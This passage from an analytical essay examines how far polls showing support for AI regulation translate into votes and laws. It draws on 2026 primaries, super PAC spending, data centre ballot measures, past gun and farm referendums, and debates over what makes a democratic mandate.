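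Results also depend on how researchers sort the answers. Second Raven put anyone who considered any effects on society in the second group, even if they had talked mostly about themselves. Sorting people by their main topic would have made that group smaller and its views probably more negative.

Battiston and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the answers about AI, automation and the labour market. It classified 37% as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 30% as "don't know" or unclassifiable. In the same survey, 66% of the control group predicted that AI would reduce the number of jobs when they had to give a figure. The two questions measured different things, because people can expect fewer jobs and still see other benefits for workers. But many of the 66% may have had only a vague idea of what AI would do to jobs before they had to give a number.

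## From support in polls to votes and laws

AIPI called its July 2024 poll results on SB 1047 a "decisive public mandate", but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A mandate is the authority voters give politicians to do something, usually by electing them after they promised to do it. Poll respondents don't give that authority, though politicians still use polls to guess what voters will reward or punish. The guess can be badly wrong if the issue has low salience, meaning it matters little to people compared with other issues when they vote.

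### Last of thirteen issues

In September 2026, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to unite the groups campaigning for AI rules. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters for Who Decides. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

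The agreement is weak evidence of support for AI laws. Few people want billionaires to decide anything on their behalf, and someone who opposes every AI law could still think the public should decide. The last-place ranking is also hard to interpret, because a ranking shows the order of the issues but not how much more one matters than another. An issue could come thirteenth and still matter a great deal to half the voters.

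Bores told Fortune that "80% of Americans want there to be more regulation on AI". *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) compares this with the 65% who told Annenberg that the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Some polls do show numbers near 80%, but most of them asked about safety standards or keeping existing rules. Bores also said that with AI, "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs", which fairly describes the polling.

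Other polls have also found that few people put AI first. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters had it among their top two issues. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% chose AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Yet in November, a majority of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

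The 3% and the majority are compatible. The NBC question allowed one answer, so somebody who cared most about prices and second most about data centres was counted only under prices. The exit poll asked people to judge data centres separately, so a voter could call ten different things a major factor. Naming data centres also brought them to mind. Both figures describe salience, but only the NBC question required people to weigh AI against everything else, which is roughly what voters have to do when choosing between two candidates.

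### One primary in Manhattan

Bores had lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat three months before launching Who Decides. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, and two rival networks of super PACs turned the race into a fight over AI. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) One network, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The other, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

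Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). According to Gioino, outside spending on the race totaled over $40 million, the most for any House primary that year.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who cared only about that issue could have chosen either man. Bores's loss therefore doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future's disagreement with Bores was also narrower than its spending suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's penalties and reporting rules before she signed it. Leading the Future supported that final version and opposed Bores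 largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. Few voters are likely to have had this distinction in mind.

The voters were also Democrats in one part of one city, choosing between people with different records, allies and personalities. A win for Bores would have been equally poor evidence about opinion on AI. The result also doesn't show that money decided the race, since the network backing him spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him.

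Adding up more races doesn't solve the problem, because the groups choose which races to enter. By early July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced primaries had won, as had every candidate Public First supported except Bores. The two networks want different laws, so the public can't support both that strongly. Both probably picked candidates who would have won without them.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with figures for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. A spokesman had advertised an overall success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

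### AI and data centres in the 2026 midterms

By the November elections, the AI argument most voters heard was about data centres. Stan reports that Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First, so the results seem to reflect a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy.

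Many voters had other issues in mind. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and roughly seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war with Iran.

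CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, both nationally and in every competitive Senate state. Most of those opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS concludes that the issue helped the party. It may have, but this result is weak evidence. If large majorities of both parties' voters oppose data centres and the Democrats win, most opponents will have voted for Democrats even if the issue changed nobody's vote. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, so the issue didn't decide their vote.

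The same problem affects an analysis by Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were boosters. That sounds damning, but Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If it was also about 87%, being a booster made no difference. (For the Senate, the article gives "two of the five" defeated Republicans as 60%, when two of five is 40%.)

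Campaign advertising provides some evidence in the other direction. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, according to Newsweek, but Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't use the issue to stand out. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives this some support, citing a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts which found that both parties had become negative about data centres since 2024, Republicans even more than Democrats. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more likely to try the issue. Either way, comparing the two groups can't establish whether the adverts worked.

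NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the poll for the campaign group Climate Power, which has an obvious interest in suggesting that the issue changed votes. The advantage means that more voters sided with Democrats on the issue, but not that it changed anybody's vote.

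Local ballot measures are much better evidence, because people voted only on data centres. There were 41, mostly proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Reason counts 39 victories for the side opposed to data centres, and Stan counts 40. These results are consistent with polls showing opposition of around 60% or more. They don't measure national opposition, because the votes took place where opponents had organised to get a measure on the ballot. But they do show that the opposition found in polls also appears in votes.

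The link between opposition to data centres and AI safety is less clear. Brookings connects the anger about data centres to electricity bills and the cost of living. A voter could reject a data centre because of its water use and have no opinion on whether developers should test frontier models. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard lines on data centres. They can reasonably claim support for stricter rules on construction, but claiming support for a pause on AI would overstate the result.

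### Polls and ballots on guns and farms

Voters haven't yet decided a national question on AI rules, so the best guide to how polled support might hold up is what has happened on other issues. Gioino compares AI with background checks for gun buyers, which close to 90% of Americans in both parties support. Congress rarely acts on gun laws, and people usually blame lobbyists. But voters decide referendums themselves, so if lobbying of legislators were the whole explanation, background checks should win referendums by enormous margins.

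High support in polls has not translated into similar support in votes. The table compares national polls with votes held later or at about the same time, including votes on farming, where surveys had found surprisingly high support for radical bans.

| Proposal | Support in national polls (%) | Vote | Support in the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on private gun sales | Close to 90 | Washington State, 2014 | 59 |
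| Background checks on private gun sales | Close to 90 | Nevada, 2016 | 50 |
| Background checks on private gun sales | Close to 90 | Maine, 2016 | 48 |
| Ban on slaughterhouses | 47 | Denver, 2024 | About 35 |
| Ban on factory farming | 49 | Sonoma County, California, 2024 | 15 |

The gun measures did about 30 to 40 points worse than the polls. Some of this gap could be because the voters of three states don't represent the whole country, but that is unlikely to explain why more than half of Maine's voters rejected background checks when only a tenth of Americans oppose them.

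One explanation is that opponents had months to make their case. The National Rifle Association campaigned against the measures in Nevada and Maine, although supporters had more money in all three states, so spending alone can't explain the gap. Opponents could also attack specific provisions, because referendum voters decide on a legal text rather than the general idea that pollsters ask about. These texts covered some transfers of guns as well as sales. In Maine, opponents warned that a hunter might need a check before lending a rifle to a friend, a small inconvenience but one that many rural voters could imagine facing.

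Status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are when in doubt, probably made this worse. Licensed gun dealers already had to run background checks, so a voter who liked the principle could think existing law was good enough. An unsure person who thinks background checks sound sensible tends to say yes in a poll, but has good reason to vote no when faced with a long legal text.

Winning the vote wasn't enough in Nevada either, because the FBI refused to carry out the new checks and the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable. The legislature had to pass a different one in 2019.

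The farming figures came from a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social change for animals. The survey asked whether people agreed with statements supporting each ban, so acquiescence may have raised the numbers. When Rethink Priorities later ran its own versions of the questions, support was close to 15%. Much of the gap between polls and votes on this issue may therefore reflect differences between polls rather than the effect of campaigns.

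Denver's slaughterhouse measure lost by nearly two to one, even though it would have closed only one lamb-processing plant and residents could have kept eating meat from elsewhere. Its opponents had spent far more than its supporters and warned about lost jobs. In Sonoma County, where the affected farms were part of the local economy, the ban on large livestock operations got only 15% of the vote. Berkeley, which had no such farms to close, approved a similar ban on the same day.

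Voters have given much more support to rules that stop short of a ban. Massachusetts approved minimum space requirements for farm animals with 78% of the vote in 2016, and California did so with 63% in 2018. Voters in AIPI's June survey on AI also preferred required safeguards to a ban.

### Would support for AI rules fall too?

A proposal with 90% support can lose 31 points, as background checks did in Washington State, and still win easily. Verasight found 67% in favour of a pause on advanced AI, and the same loss would leave it with 36%, short of a majority.

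There are reasons to expect a smaller drop for AI regulation. Most people who tell a pollster they want to ban slaughterhouses eat meat, so a ban would change what they eat, whereas a pause on more powerful models would let people keep the AI tools they already use. People may also overstate their support for animals because they believe decent people should care about them. Rethink Priorities looked for similar pressure in answers about pausing AI and found no sign of it in either direction. Gun laws have divided the parties for decades, but majorities of both Democrats and Republicans still tell pollsters they want more AI regulation.

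A campaign could make the gap between polls and votes larger. The two biggest AI political groups said they had raised over $200 million by mid-2026, according to CNBC, though they would be on different sides of many proposals. Opponents already have a tested argument in the warning about China. A pause could also hurt share prices and therefore people's pensions, a cost that hardly any poll has mentioned. Many people have thought less about AI than about guns, so a campaign has more room to change their minds.

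Status quo bias could help either side. It probably helped the opponents of data centres in November, because voting for a restriction was a way to keep the neighbourhood as it was. A campaign for a pause could appeal in the same way to people who feel that AI is changing things too fast, while its opponents would describe the pause as an untried government intervention. The outcome might depend more on which description voters accepted than on the details of the law.

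### Two views of a mandate

In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that winning an election doesn't show that voters support the winner's policies. Each person casts one vote on many issues at once, and the count doesn't record their reasons. On this view, even a candidate who promises an AI law and wins can't infer from the result that voters wanted it. Pollsters can ask about the law separately, but they usually don't ask people to give up anything else for it.

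Some people argue that low salience weakens a mandate. If voters rank AI last of 13 issues, they are effectively asking legislators to spend their time on other issues, and they are unlikely to punish a politician who ignores their views on AI. People have often thought little about issues they rank low, so the majority may disappear once they hear a serious argument against its position. Those who hold this view also think it is unfair to count only how many people support a law, because a small group that it would burden heavily may care about it intensely while most people favour it only mildly.

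The opposing view is that salience measures which issues people want handled first, and that low salience doesn't justify acting against their wishes. Most people would rank aircraft inspection near the bottom of any list of political issues, but they would be angry if a legislator took that as permission to abolish it. Voters elect representatives partly to avoid having to follow such matters themselves.

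This view depends on the preference being broad and steady, and on AI regulation in general it seems to be. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that the share of likely voters who thought the government needed to regulate AI was 61% in March 2026 and 64% in September, when 26% preferred to leave it to the market. Annenberg's figures barely changed between winter and summer. By contrast, opinion on data centres shifted sharply during 2026, although they seem to matter more to voters.

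If legislators may ignore any majority that isn't paying attention, the people who are paying attention will decide. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies. They found that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on more salient issues. In Congress, a major cryptocurrency bill recently became law after the industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC. The spending may not have caused the law, but very few voters can have been demanding it. Legislators don't always need public attention to resist an industry, though. The Senate rejected a block on state AI laws by 99 to 1 when few voters ranked AI among their top concerns.

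The second view is more convincing when the claim is modest. Steady support for regulation from two thirds of respondents is a good reason for legislators not to dismantle AI rules, and a reason to write some when they have time. It doesn't show whether the public prefers SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act or a pause. Anyone who claims a mandate for one of those needs evidence that people support it when told its downsides.

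Voters can also start to care about an issue suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans after the Supreme Court did it. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in that way. If legislators waited for a crisis, the public would care, but legislators would be writing the law in a hurry, and voters would have only just formed many of their opinions.
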